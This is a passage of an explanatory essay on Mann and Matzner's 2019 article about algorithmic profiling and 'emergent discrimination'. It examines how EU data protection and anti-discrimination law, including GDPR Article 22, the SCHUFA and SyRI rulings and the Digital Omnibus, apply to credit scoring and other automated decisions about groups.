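# Mann and Matzner's "Challenging algorithmic profiling": emergent discrimination and the limits of European law

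## The article and the European law it examines

Algorithmic profiling means finding patterns in data and using them to assign a person to a group and predict something about that person. Lenders use it to estimate who will repay, insurers to set premiums, and police and border agencies to decide whom to scrutinise. Two bodies of European Union law apply to it: data protection law, which governs what organisations may do with information about people, and anti-discrimination law, which forbids them to disadvantage people on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin. In *Challenging algorithmic profiling*, Monique Mann and Tobias Matzner (2019) ask how well each addresses the disadvantages that algorithms produce. They find data protection law poorly suited to this and consider anti-discrimination law more promising, provided it is extended to cover groups that exist only because an algorithm put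 them together.

The article is eleven pages long and appeared in volume 6, issue 2 of *Big Data & Society*, a peer-reviewed Sage journal. The Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, reissued it as a working paper in January 2020. Around that time, Mann was a research fellow in technology and regulation at the law faculty of the Queensland University of Technology in Australia. She later became a senior lecturer in criminology in Wellington, New Zealand. Matzner studied philosophy and computer science and, according to the journal Internet Policy Review, has been professor for Media, Algorithms and Society at Paderborn University in Germany since 2017.

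Mann and Matzner argue from legal texts and other scholars' research, using borrowed or hypothetical examples. They present no new data and did not audit a profiling system or survey the people it affected. Their argument therefore depends on whether they read the law correctly and whether their concepts cover something that existing ones miss.

### A loan decided by postcode

Mann and Matzner's first example is a loan application. A bank may refuse an applicant because of her postcode, without assessing her own risk of default. They point out that the postcode can stand in for things such as her neighbours' income or race.

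Suppose a bank reviews its old loans and finds that 80 of 1,000 borrowers in one postcode defaulted, compared with 30 in 1,000 across the city. It decides to refuse anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 5 per cent. The bank then refuses the next applicant from that postcode because it predicts her risk to be 8 per cent, based on those 1,000 other borrowers, though she may never have missed a payment. This prediction about her is an inference, meaning information that the bank predicted from other data rather than collected from her. She will also struggle to show that it was wrong because, as the legal scholar Antje von Ungern-Sternberg (2022) observes in *Discriminatory AI and the Law*, a person who gets no credit can hardly prove that she would have paid it back.

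A real model would use far more than one feature, but the sequence is the same. Von Ungern-Sternberg divides it into three steps. An organisation collects training data, builds a model that predicts some outcome from certain predictors, and then applies the model to a particular person. That person may have no connection to the people who supplied the training data. For example, shoppers who join a supermarket's loyalty scheme hand over their data for a discount, and a pattern in their purchases may later affect someone who has never entered the shop. Mann and Matzner start their case from the fact that organisations gather data about specific people at one place and time, use it to build a model of a group, and apply the model to different people in a different setting. The loan applicant cannot protect herself by being careful with her own data, because the bank needed only her address,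 and almost all the data that counted against her belonged to other people.

### Data protection law

Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to the protection of their personal data. Anyone who processes such data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or some other basis in law. People have the right to see the data collected about them and to have errors corrected. An independent authority must supervise compliance with these rules.

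The detailed rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018 and replaced a 1995 directive. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A name, location data or an online identifier can make someone identifiable. "Processing" covers nearly anything done with data, including collecting, storing, combining and erasing it. An organisation needs a legal ground for processing personal data, such as consent, the performance of a contract or its own legitimate interests. The definition of personal data matters most here, because the regulation's duties and rights apply only to the processing of personal data.

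Some kinds of personal data get stronger protection, including data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, and data about health or sexual orientation. Mann and Matzner note that the list omits age, financial situation, sex and gender, although people often discriminate on those grounds.

The GDPR defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, health or movements. Mann and Matzner define it more broadly, as finding correlations in datasets and using them to classify someone as a member of a group. Their definition does not require the datasets to consist of personal data. Much of their case against data protection law comes from the difference between the two definitions. The regulation has one rule aimed at decisions, Article 22, which restricts those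 based solely on automated processing.

The GDPR is under revision. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, announced in *Digital rulebook* that it had agreed a position on simplifying the Union's data protection and privacy rules. Lexie White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, and the definition that Mann and Matzner worked with remains the law until that process ends.

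### Anti-discrimination law

Anti-discrimination law forbids discrimination based on certain characteristics, called protected grounds. European law has several lists of these grounds, which differ in what they contain and whom they bind.

Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, language, religion, property, disability, age, sexual orientation and several others. The words "such as" leave the list open. Its reach is narrower than it looks, though. The official explanations, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 21* reproduces, confine it to the EU's own institutions and to member states when they are implementing EU law, and they deny that it lays down a sweeping ban across private life. (The explanations do not themselves have the force of law, but they are meant as a guide to interpretation.)

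Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights also has an open list, ending in "or other status". The Convention is separate from the EU treaties and has its own court in Strasbourg. Article 14 protects people from discrimination in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, so anyone who relies on it must connect their complaint to one of them, such as respect for private life.

The equality directives require member states to pass national laws that meet a common minimum standard. The broadest is the Race Equality Directive, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which applies to public bodies and private firms and covers employment, education, social protection, healthcare, and goods and services available to the public, including housing. According to the European Commission's summary, the Employment Equality Directive covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual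 orientation, but only in employment and vocational training. A 2004 directive extends protection against sex discrimination to goods and services.

A bank loan is a service available to the public, so the directives protect the loan applicant if the bank disadvantages her because of her ethnic origin or sex. They do not protect her against disadvantage based on age or religion, though they allow national law to do so. None of them mentions income or postcode. Mann and Matzner quote the Charter and the Convention but do not discuss the directives. This is an important omission, because the directives are the EU rules that a private lender is most likely to face in court, and their lists of protected grounds are closed.

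The directives distinguish two forms of discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive, direct discrimination occurs when someone treats one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. A bank that turns applicants away because they are Roma does this. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a particular origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has an objective justification: a legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means. (American lawyers call the two disparate treatment and disparate impact.)

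Suppose the bank refuses everyone in a certain postcode, based only on default rates, and most of the residents are Roma. The criterion is neutral on its face but plainly disadvantages Roma applicants, so the dispute is about whether it is justified. Avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, but the bank would have to show that postcode predicts default. An applicant could answer that her own repayment history would serve the purpose as well and do less harm. Once she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the directive shifts the burden of proof to the bank. It also lets national rules accept statistics as evidence. Mann and Matzner describe indirect discrimination more loosely, as practices that may discriminate inadvertently or indirectly, and leave out justification, which would be the main defence of a lender with an accurate model.

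In this example the postcode is a proxy, a feature that predicts a protected characteristic and can stand in for it. Mann and Matzner argue that the discriminatory effect can persist after a column marked "ethnic origin" is deleted from a dataset, if the remaining columns together predict ethnic origin well. Von Ungern-Sternberg expects indirect discrimination to become the more important legal category, because organisations can easily avoid direct discrimination by keeping protected characteristics out of their algorithms. Indirect discrimination is also generally easier to justify. Proxies can also harm people outside the protected group. Mann and Matzner cite Anthony Danna and Oscar Gandy's 2002 example of such a woman, who is refused a mortgage because of the race of her neighbours.

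### Actions and outcomes

Mann and Matzner compare the two bodies of law using a distinction from Gellert, de Vries, de Hert and colleagues (2013), in *A comparative analysis of anti-discrimination and data protection legislations*. Data protection law concerns certain actions, chiefly the processing of data, while anti-discrimination law concerns an outcome, whatever actions led to it.

In the bank example, a data protection lawyer would ask whether the bank had a legal ground for using the applicant's address, whether it told her what it was doing, and whether the address was correct. The bank could meet all these requirements and still refuse the whole neighbourhood. An anti-discrimination lawyer would ask how applicants of her ethnic origin fared compared with others, and the bank could fail that test even if it had handled all the data lawfully. As von Ungern-Sternberg stresses, anti-discrimination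 law applies to human and machine decisions alike, so it would make no difference whether software or a clerk had worked out the risk. Mann and Matzner add that profiling exists to tell people apart and treat them differently, which makes a law about unequal treatment the more natural place to look for an answer.

The distinction is a useful first approximation, but it oversimplifies. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions as well as the handling of data. Direct discrimination depends on both the grounds for the treatment and the result, so the distinction fits indirect discrimination better. Gellert and colleagues themselves found that the two rights have much in common: both have the same structure, increasingly operate in the same way, and protect a person's autonomy from interference. They also examined cases in which both rights apply, including *Huber*, a 2008 judgment in which the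 EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany over discriminatory processing of personal data.

### Earlier work on sorting and bias

By 2019 there was a substantial literature on what profiling does to people. David Lyon had described surveillance as "social sorting", which means putting people into categories and treating them accordingly. Simone Browne had written on the surveillance of Black people, Virginia Eubanks on the automated systems that American agencies use on the poor, and Safiya Noble on racism in search engines. Mann and Matzner also draw on Andrew Ferguson's work on policing for the idea of a feedback loop. When the police watch a group more closely, their records contain more about that group, and a system trained on those records directs still more attention to it. Mann and Matzner accept the findings of these studies, which mostly concern harms to widely recognised groups,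 and also ask about groups that have no name.

They call the result "emergent discrimination", meaning systematic disadvantage that arises from complex combinations of features and may have no direct relation to a protected ground. The term is easily confused with the older "emergent bias". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996) sorted bias into three kinds. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises when a system is used, for instance when people apply a system designed for one population to another.

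Friedman and Nissenbaum use "emergent" to describe when bias enters a system, while Mann and Matzner use it to describe the sort of group that suffers. A hiring program that begins to disadvantage women only after a firm takes it to a new country would show emergent bias, but its victims would be a group that the law has long protected. A program that marked down people with a certain mix of browsing history and musical taste from its first day would be a candidate for emergent discrimination, even if its use never changed. Mann and Matzner cite the 1996 paper in their first sentence as evidence that scholars have long known about bias in algorithms, but they do not take up its three categories.

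Mann and Matzner argue that privacy and data protection rights do not protect against the discriminatory potential of profiling because these rights focus on the individual, while algorithms turn data about specific people into models of groups, which organisations then apply to other people elsewhere. They suggest that anti-discrimination law may be more promising, though it also has limits. In their view, this law must address emergent discrimination or it risks creating new invisibilities, including groups of people whom existing safeguards do not cover. They suggest ways of addressing the problem that draw on intersectional theory, which studies discrimination specific to a combination of characteristics, such as being a Black woman, and on post-colonial theory, which traces how practices of control that developed between the West and its colonies persist today.

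## Whether data protection law can reach decisions based on group profiles

The bank refused the applicant a loan because it put her risk of default at 8 per cent. She can use the GDPR to see and dispute that figure only if it is her personal data, no matter how much harm it does her.

### Whether a prediction is personal data

In 2019 Mann and Matzner saw no consensus on whether profiles and inferences count as personal data. The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the national data protection authorities until 2018, supported the view that inferences are personal data, but its guidance was not binding. The Court of Justice had reached different conclusions in two related cases. In *YS* (2014) it held that an official's legal analysis of an application for a residence permit was not itself the applicant's personal data. In *Nowak* (2017) it held that an examiner's comments on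 an exam script were the candidate's personal data, because they assessed the candidate and could affect him.

Mann and Matzner rely on Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, two Oxford researchers on technology law and ethics, who warned that people might have only limited rights to access inferences about them. Someone who cannot see an inference can hardly correct it or find out whether the processing was lawful. Mann and Matzner add that the GDPR's duties to notify people concern the data an organisation collects, not the profiles and inferences it then creates.

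The doubt has since shrunk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes *Nowak* to mean that an inference about an identifiable person is personal data, whether or not that person supplied any of the information behind it. On this reading, the 8 per cent figure becomes the applicant's personal data as soon as the bank attaches it to her name. The same work points out that the law requires personal data to be accurate but does not explain how anyone could show that an inference is inaccurate. It is hard to see what would prove a probability inaccurate. Even if the applicant would have repaid every instalment, the figure would not be false, since the bank expected 92 out of 100 such borrowers to do the same.

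### Profiles built from anonymous data

Even if the score is personal data, the profile behind it may not be. An 8 per cent default rate among borrowers in a postcode identifies nobody. Mann and Matzner quote Wachter and Mittelstadt's warning that companies can avoid many of the law's restrictions if they anonymise data before they build profiles from it. The bank could strip the names and account numbers from its 1,000 old loan files, work out the default rate, and keep a group profile that the GDPR does not cover. The regulation would still cover the anonymising, and would apply again when the bank ran a named applicant through the model. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova concluded in 2018 that all data processing that could affect people should trigger protection. Mann and Matzner conclude from this that the law needs new grounds for judging the effects of data processing, which data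 protection rules alone may not supply.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on what counts as personal data. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to send it comments. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. Several people complained that the Board had never told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. The Court held that the comments, as personal opinions, related to the people who wrote them, and that the Board's duty to inform them did not depend on whether Deloitte could identify them. But it also held that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying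 the people concerned.

This does not refute Mann and Matzner's objection and may strengthen it. A bank that sends coded loan files to an outside modelling firm must still tell its borrowers about the firm. But if the firm cannot identify those borrowers, the GDPR may not apply to its work building the group profile.

### Article 22

Under Article 22, which lawyers sometimes call the Kafka provision, people need not accept some decisions "based solely on automated processing", including profiling. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) breaks the article down into four conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on the processing, the processing must be automated, and the effects on the person must be legal or similarly significant. One of its examples is fully automated credit scoring.

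The Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it protects even people who have never heard of it. Mann and Matzner report this reading but doubt that the rule reaches far enough. It does not cover decisions in which a human being takes some real part. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025, first published in 2019) observes that much automated decision-making in practice supplements human judgment and so appears to fall outside the rule. Article 22(2) also lets an organisation decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A lender can usually rely on a contract, and an applicant who needs the money will usually consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still demand that a human being intervene, put her own view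 and contest the decision, but she cannot require the lender to ignore her postcode.

Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The paper *The European Union general data protection regulation* says it is unclear how far this restriction covers ordinary data, such as a postcode, that serve as a proxy for sensitive data. Mann and Matzner begin with this case.

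### Individual rights and group harm

Suppose none of these difficulties arose and the applicant could use every right the GDPR gives her. She could ask for her data and find that the bank has her correct address, so there would be nothing to rectify. The records that counted against her concern 1,000 other borrowers, and she has no right to see those records or have them deleted.

The other borrowers have rights over their own records, but they could not do much for her either. If one of the 80 who defaulted persuaded the bank to erase his file and recalculate, the default rate for the postcode would fall from 8 per cent to 7.9. To bring the rate below the bank's threshold of 5 per cent, 32 of them would have to do this while all the other borrowers' files stayed in the calculation. They have no reason to try and do not know that she exists.

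Mann and Matzner's central argument against data protection law is that profiling works on classes, aggregates and patterns, so it can do harm with information that looks harmless to a data protection lawyer. They connect this with a criticism of privacy by the political scientist John Gilliom, who argued in 2001 that thinking in terms of the autonomous individual risks misrepresenting what surveillance does to people.

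The objection goes a little too far if it treats the GDPR as only a set of individual rights. Organisations must assess high-risk processing in advance, including for the risk of discrimination. The regulation also allows for collective actions, and data protection authorities can investigate without waiting for a victim to complain, order changes and impose large fines. The Dutch authority used these powers over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration had used a self-learning algorithm to look for fraud. It found that the administration's processing of applicants' nationality was discriminatory and breached the GDPR's principle of fairness. In doing so, the authority judged an outcome as well as the handling of data. It had an advantage that the loan applicant lacks, however, because everyone involved could recognise nationality as a suspect reason for treating people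 differently.

### The right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed repairing data protection law with a new "right to reasonable inferences". It would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and those that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it and why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable.

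Mann and Matzner find the proposal insufficient because it does not specifically address differential treatment or discriminatory outcomes. An inference can be well founded and still put a group at a systematic disadvantage. If 80 of 1,000 borrowers in the postcode defaulted, the bank can document its sample and method and refuse the whole neighbourhood on reliable evidence.

That is a good objection to a test of statistical reliability, but Wachter and Mittelstadt ask for more than reliability. A regulator applying their test could decide that an address is not an acceptable basis for judging whether someone pays her debts. Finland's data protection ombudsman has already done something similar under the existing rules, ordering the lender Svea Ekonomi to change its practice on the view that age alone does not describe a customer's solvency or willingness to pay. Mann and Matzner do not discuss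 this side of the proposal. They could reply that a regulator needs a theory of what is "acceptable" to explain why the bank may count an applicant's missed payments against her but not her neighbours', and that the literature on discrimination is more useful for this than the literature on data.

### Credit scores before the Court of Justice

Since 2019 the Court of Justice has made Article 22 considerably stronger. The *SCHUFA* case, decided in December 2023, began when a lender turned someone down after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit reporting agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but refused to disclose how it weighted the data, and argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision.

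If the Court had accepted this, the applicant would have been stuck between an agency that knew how the score was produced but made no decision and a lender that made the decision without knowing how the score was produced. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 where a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats a prediction as a decision once someone relies on it decisively.

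The ruling weakens Mann and Matzner's point about the word "solely", since involving a clerk at the lender who merely follows the score no longer takes the credit agency outside Article 22. The article's exceptions still apply, and the Court left the referring German court to determine whether national law validly authorised the scoring. The Court said little about discrimination. It repeated a passage in the GDPR's preamble on preventing discriminatory effects but did not consider whether SCHUFA's scores had such effects.

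*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, from February 2025, concerned what a person may learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as inadequate. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers had long disagreed about how much this requires, and the Court held that it gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula is not enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests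 on each side.

This would help the loan applicant a good deal. She might learn that with the same income and repayment history she would have got the loan at an address two streets away. If most of her neighbours are Roma, she would then have initial evidence for a claim of indirect discrimination. But she would have to ask for this information first. Grozdanovski, a legal scholar at Liège who examined automated recruitment in 2025, stresses that neither Article 22 nor the AI Act's separate right to an explanation guarantees automatic disclosure, and that both impose demanding procedural conditions.

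An explanation is less useful to someone in a group that has no name. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that the combination of her browsing history and the make of her computer lowered her score. She can ask for a human review, but if the lender had a legal ground for using the data and the data were correct, it is hard to say which rule the lender broke.

### SyRI, Bunq and the human in the loop

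The ruling that goes furthest towards recognising harm to a group came from a national court, the District Court of The Hague, in February 2020. A coalition of civil society organisations and two citizens had challenged the legislation behind System Risk Indication (SyRI), a Dutch government system that linked data about people from various sources and produced reports on those it rated as worth investigating for welfare fraud.

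The claimants in the SyRI case argued, among other things, that submitting a risk report was a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. As *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts, the court agreed that a report had a significant effect on the person, though not a legal one, but declined to decide whether Article 22 applied. It took that effect into account under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court read Article 8 in light of data protection principles and found that the legislation had too few safeguards and violated the Convention.

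The court also noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, where more poor and vulnerable people lived. It saw a risk that the system would make biased connections, based for example on lower socio-economic status or an immigration background. It could not tell whether the safeguards had neutralised this risk, because the government kept the indicators and the risk model secret. In considering socio-economic status, the court took seriously a disadvantage that none of the equality directives covers. Because organisations had challenged the legislation itself, nobody had to prove that the system had wrongly flagged a particular person.

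This reasoning helped an individual in a later Dutch case. Another risk model, in a project called GALOP II, selected addresses for checks on social assistance, and officials made home visits to a man who then claimed that they had selected him on discriminatory grounds. The Dutch Administrative High Court followed the SyRI judgment and declared the visits unlawful, because nobody could establish how the model had chosen the address and so the authorities could not refute his suspicion.

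Neither case helps the loan applicant much. Both concerned the state, which the Convention binds directly, and both were decided largely on grounds of secrecy. A government that published its indicators and added safeguards might be able to run a similar system lawfully, and a private bank would not face the same challenge under Article 8.

A case against the Dutch bank Bunq shows how easily a private bank can defeat a claim under Article 22. Bunq's monitoring system automatically flagged a customer's payment as suspicious, and the bank blocked his accounts. He asked for information about his risk profile and the logic of the screening system. The District Court of The Hague, the same court that had stopped SyRI, rejected his request. It held that there was no automated decision because every step after the flag, including the blocking, required Bunq's employees to intervene. Neither side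 nor the court mentioned discrimination, though researchers have found that this kind of screening is likely to shut out innocent customers of certain nationalities, ethnic groups or religions.

The approaches in *SCHUFA* and *Bunq* are hard to reconcile. In both cases, a machine assessed someone and people at a company acted on the assessment. The Court of Justice asked how heavily the lender relied on the score, while the court in The Hague asked whether employees had taken part. The *SCHUFA* test would seem to favour the customer if Bunq's staff confirmed nearly every flag without looking further, but the Hague court's answer was right if they often cleared customers after a proper look. To argue the point, a customer needs to know how the staff treat flags in general, which a company that wins under *Bunq* does not have to tell him.

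Human review is a useful safeguard. In *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 case on airline passenger data, the Court of Justice required the authorities to check every automated match individually by non-automated means, partly to weed out discriminatory results. But human review can also deprive a bank's customer of the right to an explanation, because the decision is then no longer based "solely" on automated processing. Mann and Matzner's objection to that word is now weaker for credit agencies, but it still holds for companies that build their own profiles and have their own staff act on them.

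### The Digital Omnibus

Legislation could still change these results in either direction. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Its amended definition of personal data would have specified that information is not necessarily personal for an organisation merely because someone could use it to identify a person. This would have widened the gap for anonymous and coded data. White reported that the European Data Protection Supervisor said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he and the European Data Protection Board, which succeeded the Working Party, also wanted the definition to state what personal data is instead of what it is not.

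The Commission also proposed to rewrite Article 22. One change would have let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision just as well, which would have helped automated lenders. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of both this change and the new definition from the member states' first compromise text. By April, a majority of national delegations wanted the new definition gone, according to a note from the Council of the EU, and their agreed position of October 2026 leaves it out.

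Other parts of that position could affect people trying to find out about a profile. The governments want to make it easier for organisations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Access requests are often the only way to obtain evidence. Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights as workers, Muna Turki noted on 17 November 2026 in netzpolitik.org's coverage under the heading *Digitaler Omnibus*. Turki was reporting on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

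The governments also want a broad legal ground for using personal data in AI, though none of these changes is law yet. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems calls this a "digital expropriation", because companies could generally assume that their own interests prevail. The governments describe the provision as a clarification with safeguards, including the existing right to object. If Schrems is right about its effect, a bank could more easily justify training a model on its old loan files.

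### Recourse outside the protected grounds

European courts and tribunals have decided only a few cases about algorithmic discrimination on protected grounds. In two of the best known, on Svea Ekonomi's credit scores and the delivery company Deliveroo's ranking of its riders, they applied discrimination law and did not consider Article 22. If an algorithm disadvantages someone on unprotected grounds, such as her income, her browsing behaviour or a combination of features that has no name, she has almost no recourse in EU law except data protection.

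Mann and Matzner consider data protection law poorly suited to the problem, but for now it is nearly the only law open to the people they are most worried about, and it has become more useful to those people since 2019. A credit applicant can probably claim her score as personal data. She can bring a credit agency's scoring under Article 22 if lenders rely on it heavily, and she can demand an explanation she can understand. She still cannot challenge a profile built from anonymous data when someone builds it, or get past the exceptions in Article 22(2) by showing that the profile is unfair to her neighbourhood. No Court of Justice ruling gives her a say in the rule that the bank applies to everyone who lives there.

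Even a successful data protection claim may also leave most of the wrong unacknowledged. The legal scholar Hakkarainen objects that the GDPR turns discrimination into a "mechanical question about abusive data processing". A court can order a company to explain a score or stop using certain data without acknowledging that the company treated a set of people as inferior risks, or that those people were already badly off. Victims of the Dutch benefits scandal got that acknowledgement from the Dutch Institute of Human Rights. After the data protection authority had dealt with the processing, the Institute found that the tax administration's selection criteria had indirectly discriminated against complainants because of their foreign origin. It could make this finding because the law already recognised foreign origin as a ground of discrimination. People whom an algorithm has grouped by browsing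 history and type of computer have no such ground to cite.

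## What emergent discrimination is and whether it counts as discrimination

An applicant grouped by browsing history and type of computer has to know whether anyone has discriminated against her before she can look for a remedy. Mann and Matzner think someone may have, but they concede that this is unclear. The answer depends on what they mean by emergent discrimination, whether an accurate prediction can be discriminatory, and which groups matter.

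### Proxies and categories without a name

A discrimination claim normally connects a bad outcome to a protected ground. According to Mann and Matzner, profiling weakens this connection in two ways. It can use a proxy for a protected ground, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnic origin, though a lawyer with the right statistics can still identify the ground. It can also use new categories that have no clear meaning to humans and may not correspond to any protected ground.

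For the second, they rely on Matthias Leese, a security researcher who wrote in 2014 about the EU's plan to screen air passengers using their booking records. In traditional profiling, experts decide which characteristics look suspicious and then search the records for them. A legislator can forbid the experts to use race or religion. In data-driven profiling, software looks for correlations and builds the profile itself. This may produce what Leese calls a "non-representational" category, which matches no existing social group. For example, the software might group passengers who paid with a certain type of card, changed their itinerary once and recently joined a frequent-flyer scheme. These passengers would not know they had anything in common, so they would be unlikely to notice if an airport started treating them as a risk.

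Leese adds that the software can revise such a category whenever new data arrive, so anyone who takes the system apart sees only the categories as they stand at that moment. He relied on the text of a proposal that had not yet become law and on other scholars' work on profiling, and did not observe a system producing these categories.

Gellert and colleagues had made a related point about the law in 2013. They expected discrimination to be based on attributes such as income, postcode, browsing behaviour and type of car, or complex combinations of them, instead of the protected grounds. Mann and Matzner treat this as the same problem as Leese's, but single attributes and complex combinations raise different problems. Everyone understands what a low income is, and people who have one know it. Legislators left income out of the equality directives and could add it, but they could not easily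 add a pattern that nobody can describe.

### Two meanings of emergent discrimination

Mann and Matzner first use "emergent discrimination" for forms of indirect discrimination based on complex combinations and correlations. They later extend it to "completely new forms of discrimination", in which neither a system's input data nor its results need relate directly to a protected ground. Their example is a system that systematically disadvantages people with a specific combination of browsing history, make of computer and favourite bands.

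The two meanings have different legal consequences. If most people with that combination are women, a lender that refuses them puts women at a particular disadvantage. Indirect discrimination law already applies, though the women may struggle to prove it and the lender may be able to justify what it did. If the combination is equally common among men and women, and among people of every ethnic origin, age and religion, the people refused would have no claim under the directives, even with perfect evidence.

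Mann and Matzner do not say which meaning they intend, and the phrase "direct relation" fits both. Their claim that some people are invisible to existing safeguards is much stronger under the second meaning. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter finds that algorithmic groups have no protection unless someone can map them onto a protected group, which is rarely possible in practice.

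### Svea Ekonomi and Deliveroo

The law can work quite well when someone can identify a protected ground. In July 2015 the finance company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from rural Finland who was trying to buy building materials online. He had no record of missed payments, and the company did not ask about his income. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* explains that the company relied on a score that gave people points according to how common bad credit was in the groups they belonged to. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language.

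Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the national equality tribunal, which prohibited the practice in March 2018 and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros to enforce the order. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports that the tribunal found direct multiple discrimination based on gender, age, language, place of residence and their combined effect. The company said it would appeal but did not.

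The case is weaker evidence for EU law than it seems, because Finnish law protects more than the directives require. Equinet lists "other" personal characteristics among the grounds that the Finnish Ombudsman covers. Sex is the only one of the four characteristics in the case that the directives plainly protect in consumer credit. Even after the ruling, FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor, reported in its *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026) that some lenders had still not checked whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law.

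The Deliveroo case concerned a ranking of food delivery riders. Purificato (2021), in *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*, describes how riders booked shifts through an app that opened at 11 a.m. for those with the best scores and at 3 p.m. or 5 p.m. for the rest, who chose from what was left. Riders lost points if they cancelled a shift less than 24 hours ahead or failed to log in within 15 minutes of its start. The system ignored the reason, so a rider who went on strike lost points like one who did not turn up.

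Three local trade unions sued. At the end of December 2020 the Court of Bologna held that this was indirect discrimination. Italian law, following the EU's employment directive, protects religion and "belief", and the court read "belief" as including trade union activity. Deliveroo gave no evidence of how its system worked, which counted against it because the burden of proof had partly shifted to the company. The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions 50,000 euros and to publish the decision.

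The Bologna court interpreted a protected ground broadly and let the unions sue without naming individual victims. Both decisions narrow the gap that worries Mann and Matzner. But neither case involved a group that software had identified. Svea Ekonomi's score used four familiar characteristics, and Deliveroo's system applied a simple rule about attendance. The riders also had unions to sue for them, whereas people who share a browsing history and a make of computer are unlikely to have such an organisation.

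### A group that overall figures hide

Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank for a loan, half of them women. The bank's model picks out a cluster of 200 applicants who share a certain combination of features. The bank refuses 60 per cent of this cluster and 10 per cent of everyone else, which is 120 people in the cluster and 980 outside it, or 11 per cent of all applicants. An auditor checking for sex discrimination would see the following refusal rates, depending on how many of the 200 are women.

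| Women in the cluster | Women refused | Men refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 | 550 of 5,000 (11%) | 550 of 5,000 (11%) |
| 160 of 200 | 580 of 5,000 (11.6%) | 520 of 5,000 (10.4%) |
| 200 of 200 | 600 of 5,000 (12%) | 500 of 5,000 (10%) |

The bank refuses members of the cluster six times as often as other applicants, yet in the first row it refuses men and women at the same rate. Even when the cluster is all women, the gap between the sexes is only two percentage points, because the cluster is such a small share of applicants.

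Someone who knows about the cluster can see a disparity in the second row. The cluster contains 3.2 per cent of the female applicants and 0.8 per cent of the male ones, so women are four times as likely to have the combination of features that counts against them. In law, indirect discrimination depends on the effect of a particular criterion, so a woman who could identify this one would have a reasonable case, whereas knowing the criterion in the first row would not help her.

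Mann and Matzner warn that some people with a protected characteristic can face discrimination even when most people with that characteristic are treated fairly. They draw on Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who introduced intersectional theory, for the point that such discrimination is hard to prove because it involves small numbers of people.

Anyone who describes the applicants in enough detail can find a group in which the bank refused everyone, because the people it refused are such a group. Mann and Matzner accept that, at a very basic level, every algorithmic judgment could count as discriminatory, so they need some way to tell which groups matter.

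### Whether an accurate system can discriminate

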